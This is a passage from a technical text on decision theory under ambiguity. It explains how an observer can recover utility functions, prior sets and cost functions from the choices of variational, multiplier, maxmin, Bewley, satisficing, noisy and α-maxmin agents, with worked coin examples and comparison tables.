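V(f) = min over p of [Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) + c(p)].

A prior with a low cost affects the value of many acts, while one with a high cost affects only the value of acts whose expected utility under it is low enough to offset the cost.

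The new axiom is *weak certainty independence*. For all acts f and g, all constant acts x and y, and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

if αf + (1 − α)x ≿ αg + (1 − α)x, then αf + (1 − α)y ≿ αg + (1 − α)y.

*The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) states certainty independence in the same form, except that the second pair of mixtures may also use a different proportion β. The weaker axiom lets the observer swap one constant act for another but not change the proportion.

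An agent's ranking satisfies weak order, monotonicity, continuity, nondegeneracy, uncertainty aversion and weak certainty independence if and only if it has a variational representation in which u is not constant and c is convex, lower semicontinuous and zero for at least one prior. Lower semicontinuity means that c never jumps upward at the limit of a sequence of priors. As before, u is unique up to scale and zero point. Multiplying u by a positive number multiplies c by the same number.

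### Shifting without scaling

The proof of the maxmin theorem used a function I that gives the value of each profile of utilities. Certainty independence gave I a shifting property, I(b + k) = I(b) + k, and a scaling property, I(αb) = α · I(b). Weak certainty independence guarantees only the shifting property.

The shifting property still holds because its proof can use a single mixing proportion. If the range of utilities is wide enough, an equal mixture with a constant act of utility 0 turns the profile 2b into b and a sure 2I(b) into a sure I(b). These two mixtures are equally good. By the axiom, they remain equally good if the constant act has utility 2k instead, which makes them b + k and a sure I(b) + k.

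The scaling proof fails at its first step, which changes the weight on two equally good acts from 1 to α. Weak certainty independence does not cover such a change.

Uncertainty aversion still restricts how scaling can fail. For any two profiles a and b, shifting b to make them equally good, as in the proof of superadditivity, now gives

I(αa + (1 − α)b) ≥ α · I(a) + (1 − α) · I(b),

so I is concave. Setting b to the constant profile 0 gives I(αa) ≥ α · I(a). Halving the stakes may therefore leave a bet worth more than half its former value, but never less. An observer who sees an agent become less cautious, per unit of stake, as the stakes grow can rule out every variational representation.

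*Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (Fabbri, Principi and Stanca, 2024) discusses a 2019 experiment by Baillon and Placido in which about 40% of the subjects satisfied the shifting property and about another 40% became more tolerant of ambiguity as they became better off. Almost half had decreasing relative ambiguity aversion, under which halving the stakes at least halves the value. A variational agent can satisfy that only in the borderline case where value is exactly proportional to the stakes. So the weaker axiom fits more people than certainty independence does, but it is still a substantial assumption about any particular agent.

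### Recovering the cost of a prior

Suppose the observer has already measured u with lotteries. Let x_f be the certainty equivalent of an act f. Since the value of f is a minimum over priors, no prior can give a lower total:

u(x_f) ≤ Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) + c(p) for every p.

Each observed certainty equivalent therefore puts a floor under the cost of every prior. The highest of these floors is

c*(p) = sup over f of [u(x_f) − Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s))],

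where "sup" means the maximum, or the limit the values approach if there is no maximum. In words, c*(p) is the most by which the agent's valuation of any act exceeds the act's expected utility under p.

No valid cost function can be lower than c*, and c* itself reproduces the agent's choices. Because I is concave, some flat surface touches its graph at a given profile b and never falls below it. Monotonicity makes the slopes of this surface nonnegative, and the shifting property makes them add up to 1, so they form a prior p. I minus expected utility under p is then largest at b. The cost c*(p) equals this maximum, so adding it to the expected utility of b under p gives I(b).

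For the maxmin agent whose priors for the untested coin put P(A) between 0.4 and 0.6, the formula recovers the prior set. Under P(A) = 0.5, no act has an expected utility below the agent's value for it, so the cost is 0. Under P(A) = 0.3, a bet of t on A has an expected utility of 0.3t, but the agent values it at 0.4t. The gap of 0.1t grows without limit as t grows, so the cost is infinite. Maxmin expected utility is the special case in which c is 0 on the prior set C and infinite elsewhere, and subjective expected utility is the further case in which C contains a single prior.

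Another cost function gives the familiar mean-variance rule. Suppose the agent has a best guess q and the cost of p is θ · Σₛ (p(s) − q(s))²/q(s), for some positive number θ. Hashidate (2026) shows in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* that the value of an act is then its mean utility under q minus 1/(4θ) times the variance of its utility under q. This holds as long as the act's highest utility exceeds the mean by less than 2θ.

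### When utility is bounded

The calculation for P(A) = 0.3 assumed unlimited stakes. Suppose instead that the agent's utilities all lie between 0 and 1. The largest gap then comes from a bet of 1 on A, so c*(0.3) is 0.1. For any prior, c* is the distance from P(A) to the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. But the original cost, which is infinite outside the interval, still represents the same choices, and so does a cost equal to five times c*.

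Maccheroni and colleagues showed that c is unique if utility is unbounded above or below, and identified the minimal cost c* for the general case. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues showed in 2014 that there is also a largest cost, d*. A convex and lower semicontinuous function represents the agent's preferences if and only if it lies between c* and d*. For a maxmin agent, d* is 0 on C and infinite elsewhere.

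An observer who knows that the agent is a maxmin agent can therefore still recover C. The costs c* and d* differ only on priors that never lower the minimum within the available stakes. For example, the minimal cost of the prior P(A) = 0.3 is 0.1, so the unit bet on A totals 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 under that prior, the same as at the interval's lower end.

The choice of cost function matters when predicting what the agent will do at higher stakes. If priors outside the interval have infinite cost, a bet of 2 on A is worth 0.8. With the minimal cost function, the worst prior is P(A) = 0, which has an expected utility of 0 and a cost of 0.4, so the same bet is worth 0.4. Choices with utilities between 0 and 1 are consistent with both cost functions. A trader whose takings range from 0 to 100 dollars, or a program that receives a score between 0 and 1, has bounded utility in this sense.

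### Multiplier preferences

The best-known variational agents come from macroeconomics. In 2001 Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent described a decision-maker who has a best guess q about the probabilities but worries that it is wrong. The cost of a prior p is θ · R(p‖q), where

R(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) · log(p(s)/q(s))

is the *relative entropy* of p with respect to q, a measure of how far p is from q. It is 0 if p = q and positive otherwise. The number θ measures the agent's trust in q. If θ is infinite, the agent maximizes expected utility under q.

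These *multiplier preferences* are easy to work with because the minimum has an explicit formula:

V(f) = −θ · log Σₛ q(s) · exp(−u(f(s))/θ).

To prove the formula, let p* be the distribution that gives each state s a probability proportional to q(s) · exp(−u(f(s))/θ). Compared with q, it shifts probability from good states to bad ones. Substituting p* into the definition of relative entropy shows that, for every p, expected utility plus θ · R(p‖q) equals the right-hand side of the formula plus θ · R(p‖p*). The last term is never negative and is zero only at p = p*, so p* is the worst prior and the formula gives the minimum.

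### Telling the models apart by changing the stakes

Suppose a multiplier agent thinks heads and tails equally likely for the untested coin, so q(A) = 0.5, and has θ ≈ 1.216. Its value for a unit bet on A is

−1.216 × log(0.5 + 0.5 × exp(−1/1.216)) ≈ 0.400,

the same as the maxmin agent's. By symmetry, it also values a unit bet on not-A at 0.400. Like the maxmin agent, it values an equal mixture of the two bets at 0.5. The two agents also agree when a constant is added to both payoffs, because both satisfy the shifting property. They differ as soon as the stake changes.

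| Stake on A, in utility | Maxmin value | Multiplier value | Multiplier agent's worst P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.628 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 4.000 | 0.843 | 0.0003 |

The multiplier agent's choices in the first row directly violate certainty independence. The agent is indifferent between the unit bet and a sure 0.4. If the observer mixes each equally with a sure 0, the agent strictly prefers the halved bet, worth 0.224, to a sure 0.2.

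The last row is more extreme. The multiplier agent never values the bet above θ · log 2 ≈ 0.843, however large the prize on A. This bound is the cost of the prior that gives A zero probability, and under that prior the size of the prize doesn't matter.

One certainty equivalent can't test the multiplier model, because the observer uses it to find θ. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2008) describes the measurement. A bet at known odds reveals the curvature of u, and the difference between its certainty equivalent and that of an ambiguous bet then determines θ. Here the difference between 0.5 and 0.4 gives θ ≈ 1.216, provided the observer assumes q is even. Only a bet at a second stake can show whether the agent is a multiplier agent, a maxmin agent or neither.

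### Axioms for relative entropy

Maccheroni and colleagues doubted that any meaningful conditions on choice would single out relative entropy. They regarded it as a convenient special case, much as economists regard certain standard utility functions. Strzalecki found that three of Savage's axioms are enough. A variational preference is a multiplier preference if and only if it also satisfies:

- the sure-thing principle;
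- Savage's condition on bets, that if the agent would rather stake a prize on E than on F, it would do so for any other pair of better and worse prizes too;
- small-event continuity, which says that if f ≻ g, the observer can divide the states into finitely many events so small that putting any fixed outcome on one of them, in either act, leaves f strictly better.

The reference prior q is then unique, and θ is unique once the scale of u is fixed.

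These axioms lead to a relative-entropy cost even though none of them refers to entropy. Savage's axioms imply that the agent ranks acts by a *second-order expected utility*, Σₛ q(s) · φ(u(f(s))), where φ is some increasing function that transforms the utility in each state before averaging. Variational preferences also require that adding the same amount of utility in every state never changes a ranking. Only linear and exponential functions have that property, and uncertainty aversion rules out the convex exponentials. This leaves φ(u) = −exp(−u/θ), or a linear φ for an expected-utility maximizer. The explicit formula for multiplier preferences then turns the exponential into a relative-entropy cost.

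Small-event continuity needs a rich set of states, as it did for Savage, so the theorem does not apply to a single toss of the untested coin.

### Why the observer needs lotteries

An observer who sees only choices among Savage's acts can't distinguish multiplier preferences from expected utility. In Strzalecki's example, two agents have the same q. The first maximizes expected utility with u(x) = −exp(−x), so it is averse to risk but trusts q completely. The second has multiplier preferences with u(x) = x and θ = 1, so it is neutral to risk but distrusts q.

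The second agent values an act that pays x(s) dollars in state s at −log Σₛ q(s) · exp(−x(s)). This is an increasing function of the first agent's expected utility, −Σₛ q(s) · exp(−x(s)). The two agents therefore always make the same choices, so we can't tell them apart however many of these choices we observe. Any expected-utility maximizer whose utility is bounded above also has a multiplier representation for every value of θ.

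Lotteries distinguish the two agents. If q is even, both value a 1-dollar bet on the untested coin at 38 cents. The first agent also values a 1-dollar bet on a coin known to be fair at 38 cents, because it treats all probabilities alike. The second values that bet at 50 cents, because it has no doubts about the stated odds. Strzalecki shows that a second source of subjective uncertainty can replace the lotteries if the agent is not worried about misspecification in that source.

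An adviser estimating how much the second agent would gain from better information about the probabilities would get different answers from the two representations, although both fit its choices among plain acts. Maxmin agents are easier to identify, since standard sequences usually recover both u and C without lotteries.

How the observer describes the states also affects which choices a multiplier agent can make. If the states for Ellsberg's three-colour urn are the colours of the ball drawn, the agent satisfies the sure-thing principle and so can't make the majority's choices. Suppose instead that the states are the possible numbers of black balls, from 0 to 60, and each bet yields a lottery in each state. A bet on red then has a 1/3 chance of winning in every state and a bet on "black or yellow" has a 2/3 chance, so both are constant acts. The chances of winning the other two bets, on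 black and on "red or yellow", vary with the number of black balls. If the agent's best guess averages 30 black balls, each varying bet has the same average chance of winning as the constant act it competes with but is worth less to the agent, who therefore chooses as the majority does.

### Doubts about several models at once

The multiplier agent starts from one model. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) considers a decision-maker who has a set Q of models, such as a policy maker with several climate models, and suspects that none of them is right. The cost of a prior is its distance from the nearest model in Q. If that cost is infinite for every prior outside Q, the agent applies maxmin to the models in Q and ignores the possibility that all of them are wrong.

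Their axioms concern two rankings, one for the agent's considered judgments, which may leave some acts unranked, and one for its actual choices. Imposing certainty independence on the first ranking forces the agent to ignore misspecification, so the theory needs the weak version. The theory takes Q as given and does not infer it from behavior. As with the two coin machines, an observer who sees only choices could recover at most the closed convex hull of Q.

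Statisticians face a similar problem when they choose an estimator but don't fully trust their model. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) finds that the same axioms distinguish the criteria a statistician might use. Certainty independence leads to a worst case over a fixed set of distributions, and the sure-thing principle leads to a relative-entropy cost. The paper also axiomatizes a combination, with a relative-entropy cost inside a set and an infinite cost outside it. Since the framework includes losses of every size, the unboundedness condition for a unique cost holds. But the axioms compare constant losses, and in most estimation problems no available estimator has the same loss whatever the truth is, so the cost is unique only given choices that the statistician will never face.

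Caution about each model and caution about which model to use can also have separate parameters. In Hashidate's version, λ multiplies a relative-entropy penalty for departing from any one model, and ξ multiplies another for departing from the agent's weights on the models. As with θ, lower values mean more caution. He proves that the two penalties combine into a single relative-entropy penalty if and only if λ = ξ.

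His example has two equally weighted forecasts for the economy. One gives boom, normal and crash probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the other gives 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. If λ = ξ, the agent chooses exactly like a multiplier agent whose best guess is the average forecast, (0.35, 0.30, 0.35). The observer can't recover the two forecasts, because a less extreme pair, such as (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.30, 0.40), has the same average and leads to the same choices.

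If λ = 1 and ξ = 3, the choices reveal more. The forecasts agree about the normal state, so the value of a claim that pays only in that state depends on λ alone, and a multiplier formula reproduces it with θ = 1. For a claim that pays only in a boom, the formula needs θ ≈ 1.062, because part of the claim's uncertainty comes from disagreement between the forecasts. No single θ and best guess fit both claims. An observer who already knows the forecasts and their weights can use the difference between the two θ values to work out λ and ξ separately.

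Knowing only that one agent is more cautious than another is less informative. For two variational agents with the same u, the formula for c* implies that the first values every act no higher than the second does exactly when the first's minimal cost is no higher at every prior. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) splits this comparison into two parts for agents with several models. Lower penalties for departing from a model make an agent more reluctant to give up a sure outcome for an uncertain act, and so does a more pessimistic way of combining the models' evaluations. Greater reluctance alone therefore doesn't show which is responsible.

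### Weaker axioms and what they identify

An observer might not want to assume even the shifting property. *Uncertainty Averse Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2011) assumes independence only for choices among constant acts, along with uncertainty aversion and the other basic axioms. An act's value is then the minimum of G(t, p) over all priors p, where t is the act's expected utility under p and G increases with t. Variational preferences are the case G(t, p) = t + c(p). The confidence preferences of Chateauneuf and Faro are another case, in which G divides t by a measure of confidence in p. Scaling then holds when utility is measured from the worst outcome, but shifting may not.

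The same reasoning that gave c* gives a smallest G. Its value at each t and p is the highest value the agent assigns to any act whose expected utility under p is at most t.

Dropping uncertainty aversion while keeping weak certainty independence allows for agents that sometimes seek ambiguity. Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, represents such an agent as an optimistic self that picks a cost function and a pessimistic self that then picks the worst prior. Another formula, in which the pessimistic self moves first, fits exactly the same choices, so the observer can determine the value of every act, given u, but not which self moves first.

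The table compares the main theorems. All assume weak order, monotonicity, continuity and nondegeneracy, and all but the first also assume uncertainty aversion. In each theorem, u is unique up to scale and zero point.

| Independence axiom | Value of an act f | What else the choices identify |
|---|---|---|
| Full independence | Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s)) | The probability P |
| Certainty independence | Lowest expected utility over C | The prior set C, among closed convex sets |
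| Weak certainty independence | Lowest value of expected utility plus c(p), over all p | The cost c if utility is unbounded; otherwise only the smallest and largest valid costs |
| Weak certainty independence and Savage's three axioms | −θ · log Σₛ q(s) · exp(−u(f(s))/θ) | The best guess q, and θ once the scale of u is fixed |
| Independence for constant acts only | Lowest value of G(expected utility under p, p), over all p | The smallest valid G |

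## Agents that optimize weakly

So far the agent could rank any two acts and always took the better one. A *weak optimizer* does not always pick a best option. Its preferences may be incomplete, it may accept any option that is good enough, or its choices may be noisy. An observer can still recover a utility function and a set of priors for many such agents, but often needs a different kind of record.

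### Unanimity among priors

Maxmin expected utility keeps completeness and weakens independence. The economist Truman Bewley did the reverse. An agent with *Bewley preferences* has a prior set C and finds f at least as good as g only when every prior in C supports that ranking:

f ≿* g if and only if Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) ≥ Σₛ p(s) · u(g(s)) for every p in C.

The star marks a ranking that may be incomplete. Suppose P(A) for the untested coin again ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 across C, and u(x) = x. The agent finds a unit bet on A at least as good as a sure 0.4, and a sure 0.6 at least as good as the bet. But it cannot rank the bet against a sure 0.5.

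*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) shows that a ranking has this form, with a non-constant u, if and only if it is reflexive (every act is at least as good as itself) and transitive, ranks every pair of constant acts, and satisfies monotonicity, continuity, nondegeneracy and full independence. Because the agent can rank all constant acts, any incompleteness comes from its beliefs, not its tastes. C is unique among closed convex sets, and u is unique up to scale and zero point.

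Full independence holds because mixing f and g with the same act multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by α under every prior, so the sign of the difference never changes. Hedging doesn't violate independence either. The agent cannot rank the bet on A against the bet on not-A. If the observer mixes each equally with the bet on not-A, the agent faces a sure 0.5 and the bet on not-A, which it also cannot rank.

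To find C, the observer looks for the best sure outcome that the agent considers f at least as good as. That outcome's utility is f's lowest expected utility over C, and these lowest values determine C, as they do for a maxmin agent. An incomplete ranking is hard to observe, however. Bewley's answer was inertia, which *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2024) describes as choice against a status quo. The agent gives up what it has only for something better under every prior, so the observer can make g the default, offer f, and see whether the agent switches.

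### Choosing the sure option when in doubt

An agent without a status quo has to choose somehow. Gilboa and colleagues give it two rankings. The incomplete ranking ≿* contains the preferences that the agent could convince others are right. The complete ranking ≿ contains its actual choices, which others cannot convince it are wrong. Two conditions connect them:

- *Consistency.* If f ≿* g, then f ≿ g.
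- *Default to certainty.* If x is a constant act and f ≿* x does not hold, then x ≻ f.

Suppose ≿* is a Bewley preference with utility u and prior set C, and ≿ is complete, transitive and continuous. If the two rankings satisfy both conditions, then ≿ is a maxmin preference with the same u and C.

The conditions make the two rankings agree on constant acts, so ≿ inherits monotonicity, and every act f has a constant act x that the agent finds equally good. Then f ≿* x must hold, because otherwise default to certainty would make x strictly better than f. So the utility of x is at most f's lowest expected utility over C. If it were strictly lower, some constant act y would have a utility equal to that lowest expected utility, and f ≿* y would hold. By consistency, the agent would find f at least as good as y, and therefore strictly better than x, which contradicts f and x being equally good.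 The value of f is therefore its lowest expected utility over C.

An agent that takes the certain outcome whenever it cannot justify the alternative satisfies both certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, even though neither is among the assumptions about ≿.

Gilboa and colleagues concede that this caution is extreme. Consistency alone implies only that a maxmin agent's choices use a subset of the priors behind its incomplete ranking. An agent that cannot rule out any P(A) between 0.4 and 0.6 might choose as if the range were 0.45 to 0.55, or settle on 0.5 and maximize expected utility. An observer who sees only forced choices recovers the narrower set and cannot tell how much the agent left unranked.

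*Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2016) completes an incomplete ranking differently, by letting the agent choose f over g whenever at least one prior in C favours f. The agent may then take a sure 0.45 over the bet on A, because P(A) could be 0.4, and the bet over a sure 0.5, because P(A) could be 0.6. Yet it never takes a sure 0.45 over a sure 0.5, so this completion violates transitivity, whereas the maxmin completion violates independence. The observer can still recover C, because the agent sometimes takes the bet over any sure amount up to 0.6 and sometimes turns it down for any sure amount from 0.4.

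Even maxmin choices do not reveal which incomplete ranking the agent started with. Echenique and colleagues study an agent that ranks f above g only if f's lowest expected utility exceeds g's highest. Suppose P(A) is between 0.4 and 0.6. This agent cannot rank a bet that pays 1 if A occurs above one that pays 0.9, because the first bet's lowest expected utility is 0.4 and the second's highest is 0.54. A Bewley agent compares the bets under one prior at a time, and ranks the first higher because it is better under every prior. Both agents can complete their rankings to the same maxmin preference.

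### Tolerating small losses

*Objective Rationality and Uncertainty Averse Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, 2011) also links variational preferences to a Bewley ranking, using a weaker caution condition. If the agent cannot justify preferring f to a sure outcome x, it may still choose f, but it values f at most a fixed amount of utility above x. When utility is unbounded above, C is then exactly the set of priors with finite cost, and those costs have an upper bound.

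For the multiplier agent with a best guess of P(A) = 0.5, the penalty on every P(A) from 0 to 1 is finite, at most θ · log 2, so C contains every distribution. If the agent's choices came from a Bewley ranking in this way, that ranking would compare two acts only when one was at least as good as the other on both sides of the coin. The agent would use its best guess only when it was forced to choose.

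Faro (2014), in *Variational Bewley Preferences*, changes the unanimity rule itself. Each prior p has a tolerance c(p), and

f ≿* g if and only if Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) + c(p) ≥ Σₛ p(s) · u(g(s)) for every p.

The agent accepts f in place of g if, under each prior, the expected loss from switching is within that prior's tolerance. The motivating example is a central banker who listens to many economists but overrides the less trusted ones when they predict only a small loss. If every tolerance is zero or infinite, the rule reduces to Bewley's.

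Small losses can add up, so this ranking may violate transitivity as well as completeness. In one of Faro's examples, the tolerance is (P(A) − 1/2)². The agent finds a unit bet on A at least as good as a sure 1/4, and a sure 1/4 at least as good as a bet of 3/8 on not-A. Under the prior P(A) = 0, the tolerance is 1/4. Switching from the bet on not-A to the sure 1/4 loses 1/8, and switching from the sure 1/4 to the bet on A loses 1/4, so each step is within the tolerance. Switching directly from the bet on not-A to the bet on A loses 3/8, which exceeds the tolerance, so the agent does not rank the bet on A at least as high. Whether someone could exploit such an agent depends on how it handles a sequence of choices.

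The tolerances are as easy to define from behavior as the costs of a variational agent:

c*(p) = sup over all pairs with f ≿* g of [Σₛ p(s) · u(g(s)) − Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s))].

This is the largest expected loss under p that the agent ever accepts. It is the only valid tolerance function if u takes every real value, but not if u is bounded. Faro also proves the counterpart of the completion theorem. If the agent takes the sure option when in doubt, its choices are variational, with the same u and cost function c. Consistency must be limited to comparisons with constant acts, because requiring it for all pairs would make the original ranking transitive and turn it back into a Bewley preference.

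### Accepting what is good enough

In 1955 Herbert Simon described agents that *satisfice*, meaning that they stop searching once they find an option that is good enough. Suppose an agent accepts an act exactly when its maxmin value is at least t. The observer presents one act at a time and records whether the agent accepts it.

An observer might rank accepted options above rejected ones and treat options with the same verdict as equally good. This ranking is complete and transitive, but it violates even weak certainty independence. With t = 0.5, the agent accepts a sure 0.6 and rejects a sure 0.4. It accepts both when each is mixed equally with a sure 1, but only the first when each is mixed equally with a sure 0.5. No maxmin or variational formula can therefore represent this ranking, although the value that determines the verdicts has the maxmin form.

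The boundary between acceptance and rejection nevertheless reveals u and C, as long as t lies strictly between the utilities of the worst and best outcomes. Take an outcome a above the threshold and an outcome b below it, and find the lowest probability π of getting a, and otherwise b, at which the agent accepts. Then π · u(a) + (1 − π) · u(b) = t, so

(u(a) − t) / (t − u(b)) = (1 − π) / π.

Repeating this with other outcomes measures how far each one is from the threshold, in a common unit. Suppose the trader accepts any gamble it values at least as much as a sure 36 dollars. It accepts a gamble between 100 dollars and nothing if the chance of winning is at least 60%, and a gamble between 64 dollars and nothing if the chance is at least 75%. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, the threshold is 0.6 and the utility of 64 dollars is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8.

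The observer can then infer the set of priors, C, from which acts the agent accepts. The maxmin value of a mixture of any act with a constant act is the weighted average of their two values, so the observer can bring any act to the boundary by mixing it with a suitable sure outcome. For example, suppose an agent with t = 0.5 rejects the unit bet on A but accepts an equal mixture of the bet and a sure outcome once that outcome is worth 0.6. The bet is then worth 0.4, so the lowest P(A) in C is 0.4. The same test on not-A gives the highest P(A). Repeating the test for every act gives the whole maxmin function, which determines C.

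The method extends to a variational satisficer with unbounded utility. Its minimal cost c*(p) is the largest amount by which an accepted act's expected utility under p falls short of t.

The observer never sees the agent choose between two accepted options. The observer infers that the trader likes 100 dollars more than 64 because a smaller chance of 100 is enough for the trader to accept. This inference assumes that the trader also uses expected utility away from the boundary. An agent that cares only whether an option passes would accept and reject the same options, and so would a Bewley agent that holds a sure t and switches to any act at least as good as t under every prior in C.

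The method fails if the observer sees only which option the agent takes from each menu. When an agent takes the first acceptable option it finds, its choice shows that this option was acceptable, but the agent may have rejected the others or never looked at them. If the search order is unknown and can vary between menus, any record of choices is consistent with an agent that finds every option acceptable and looked at the chosen one first each time.

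Repeated choices can reveal some of a satisficing agent's preferences. *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) models such an agent with fixed preferences and a search order that changes at random. The agent's choices vary only among options that have some chance of being chosen from every menu containing them, and all other choices must fit ordinary utility maximization. The observer can therefore learn how the agent ranks options that are not good enough, but not how it ranks those that are. If the search order has the same distribution for every menu, the choices also fit an agent that always maximizes a randomly fluctuating utility.

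### Noisy choice

Another common model, which researchers often use to infer rewards from behavior, makes better options more likely without making them certain. The agent picks f from a menu with probability

exp(βV(f)) / Σ exp(βV(g)),

where the sum runs over every act g in the menu and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect optimizer.

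Individual choices now sometimes violate transitivity. But if β is positive, the agent picks f over g at least half the time exactly when V(f) ≥ V(g). The ranking by choice frequency therefore satisfies the same axioms as the ranking by V, so the earlier theorems apply to it, and the observer can recover a maxmin agent's C.

The frequencies also carry information about strength of preference, because the logarithm of the odds of choosing f over g is β · (V(f) − V(g)). This gives the product of β and the difference in value, but not either factor alone, so an observer can't separate how much the agent cares from how carefully it chooses. Replacing V by aV + b and β by β/a, for any positive a, leaves every probability the same. For example, a maxmin agent with β = 10 that values the bet on A at 0.4 picks it over a sure 0.5 about 27% of the time. If its utilities were ten times as large and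 β were 1, it would pick the bet equally often.

Noise does not affect the identification of C, because C has no units. A variational agent's costs do have units, so the observer learns only the products β · u and β · c. For a multiplier agent, the observer learns β · θ but not θ itself. For an expected-utility agent, the observer must assume that β is positive to identify even the direction of the objective, because reversing the signs of both β and u does not change the predicted choices.

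A *quantilizer* instead samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution over options, ranked by V. The base distribution could be how often a person would choose each option. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2016 for AI systems that should not push an objective to its extreme. If the base distribution gives the two best options, f and g, probabilities of 15% and 5%, a quantilizer with q = 20% picks them 75% and 25% of the time, whichever of the two is better. An observer who fitted the exponential model would calculate β · (V(f) − V(g)) = log 3 ≈ 1.1 and might conclude that the agent prefers the worse option.

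Knowing the base distribution solves this problem. Suppose it makes the two options in each pair equally likely, and q = 80%. The quantilizer then picks the better option 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of the time, no matter how much better it is. From pairwise frequencies, the observer can infer q and the complete ranking of acts, and therefore u and C, with no unknown β. The observer can also use these frequencies to distinguish the two models. As one option gradually improves, the exponential agent's probability of choosing it rises smoothly through one half, while the quantilizer's jumps from 37.5% to 62.5%.

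### An agent that refuses both options

Suppose an agent holds a sure payoff of 0.5, and the observer offers to exchange it for a unit bet on A or a unit bet on not-A. The agent refuses both. It may be indifferent, undecided or inert, or it may prefer certainty or be satisfied with what it has. Four further offers distinguish these explanations. The cautious and satisfied agents in the table are both maxmin agents with P(A) between 0.4 and 0.6, but the satisfied one stops looking for better options once it has at least 0.5.

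| Agent | Has 0.5, offered the bet on A plus 0.02 | Has the bet on A, offered 0.5 | Has 0.5, offered 0.6 | Has 0, offered 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: P(A) = 0.5 | Switches | Either | Switches | Switches |
| Undecided: Bewley, P(A) from 0.4 to 0.6 | Keeps | Keeps | Switches | Switches |
| Cautious: maxmin | Keeps | Switches | Switches | Switches |
| Satisfied: threshold 0.5 | Keeps | Switches | Keeps | Switches |
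| Inert | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

A small bonus is enough to sway an indifferent agent but not an undecided one. The undecided agent takes the bet on A only when the bonus exceeds 0.1, so the bonus it needs also measures the width of its prior set. Reversing the default distinguishes indecision from caution, because the undecided agent keeps whichever option it starts with. The offers of sure outcomes are informative because a Bewley agent can rank all constant acts, but they would be less informative about an agent that is undecided about the outcomes themselves.

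Some undecided agents pick arbitrarily instead of sticking to a default, so their choices vary as an indifferent agent's might. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that choices can still distinguish the two cases. If f and g are equally good, they must compare in the same way with every third option, whereas if the agent cannot rank them, some third option may beat only one of them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues base a procedure on a similar idea, for agents that choose whatever some prior favours. The observer mixes f with a little of a better act and g with a little of a worse one. If the agent then always picks f's mixture, however small the added amounts, f was at least as good as g under every prior.

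Experiments suggest that people are often undecided. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let subjects postpone a choice between lotteries at a small cost. An indifferent person has no reason to pay to postpone, and they concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete, though someone who expects to learn more might also pay to wait. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), models of incomplete preferences best fit 22% of subjects. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) worked out which choices are possible under broad classes of complete preferences, including those of people who randomize to hedge. Choices that violated subjective expected utility were often not possible under any of these preferences either. An observer who fitted a maxmin or variational model to such choices would mistake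 indecision for caution.

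## What the recovered priors and utility mean

Suppose an observer has ruled out indecision and finds that an agent's choices about the untested coin fit the maxmin formula with P(A) from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent may not believe that the chance of heads lies in that range, because the uniqueness theorem compares only maxmin formulas in which an outcome has the same utility in every state. If other formulas are allowed, the same choices can come from an agent that considers a wider range of probabilities but is less cautious, or from one that values money differently depending on what happens.

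### Wide beliefs or strong caution

In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz suggested judging an option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. Applied to a prior set C, this gives *α-maxmin expected utility*:

V(f) = α · (lowest expected utility of f over C) + (1 − α) · (highest expected utility of f over C).

In this section, α is the weight on the worst case, and λ is the proportion in a mixture. Maxmin expected utility is the case α = 1. The three agents below have very different beliefs.

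| α | P(A) in the prior set | Value of a unit bet on A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

By symmetry, each agent also values a bet on not-A at 0.4. These two values determine the ranking of every act that depends on the coin. The three agents therefore rank all acts identically, even though the agent with α = 0.6 has ruled out nothing about the coin.

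Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, work out how far this goes. Leave aside α = 1/2 and sets with a single prior. The choices then determine u and whether α is above or below 1/2, but usually not α itself. When two weights α₁ ≤ α₂ are both above 1/2, they give the same choices exactly when the prior sets satisfy

C₁ = {γP + (1 − γ)Q : P and Q in C₂}, with γ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1)/(2α₁ − 1).

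Since γ is at least 1, C₁ contains C₂ and usually extends beyond it. If m and M are the lowest and highest expected utilities of an act over C₂, the lowest over C₁ is γm − (γ − 1)M and the highest is γM − (γ − 1)m. Weighting these by α₁ and 1 − α₁ and adding them gives α₂m + (1 − α₂)M. For the coin, moving from α = 1 to α = 0.75 gives γ = 1.5, which widens the interval from 0.4–0.6 to 0.3–0.7. Probabilities can't be negative, so α for the coin can be anything from 0.6 to 1.

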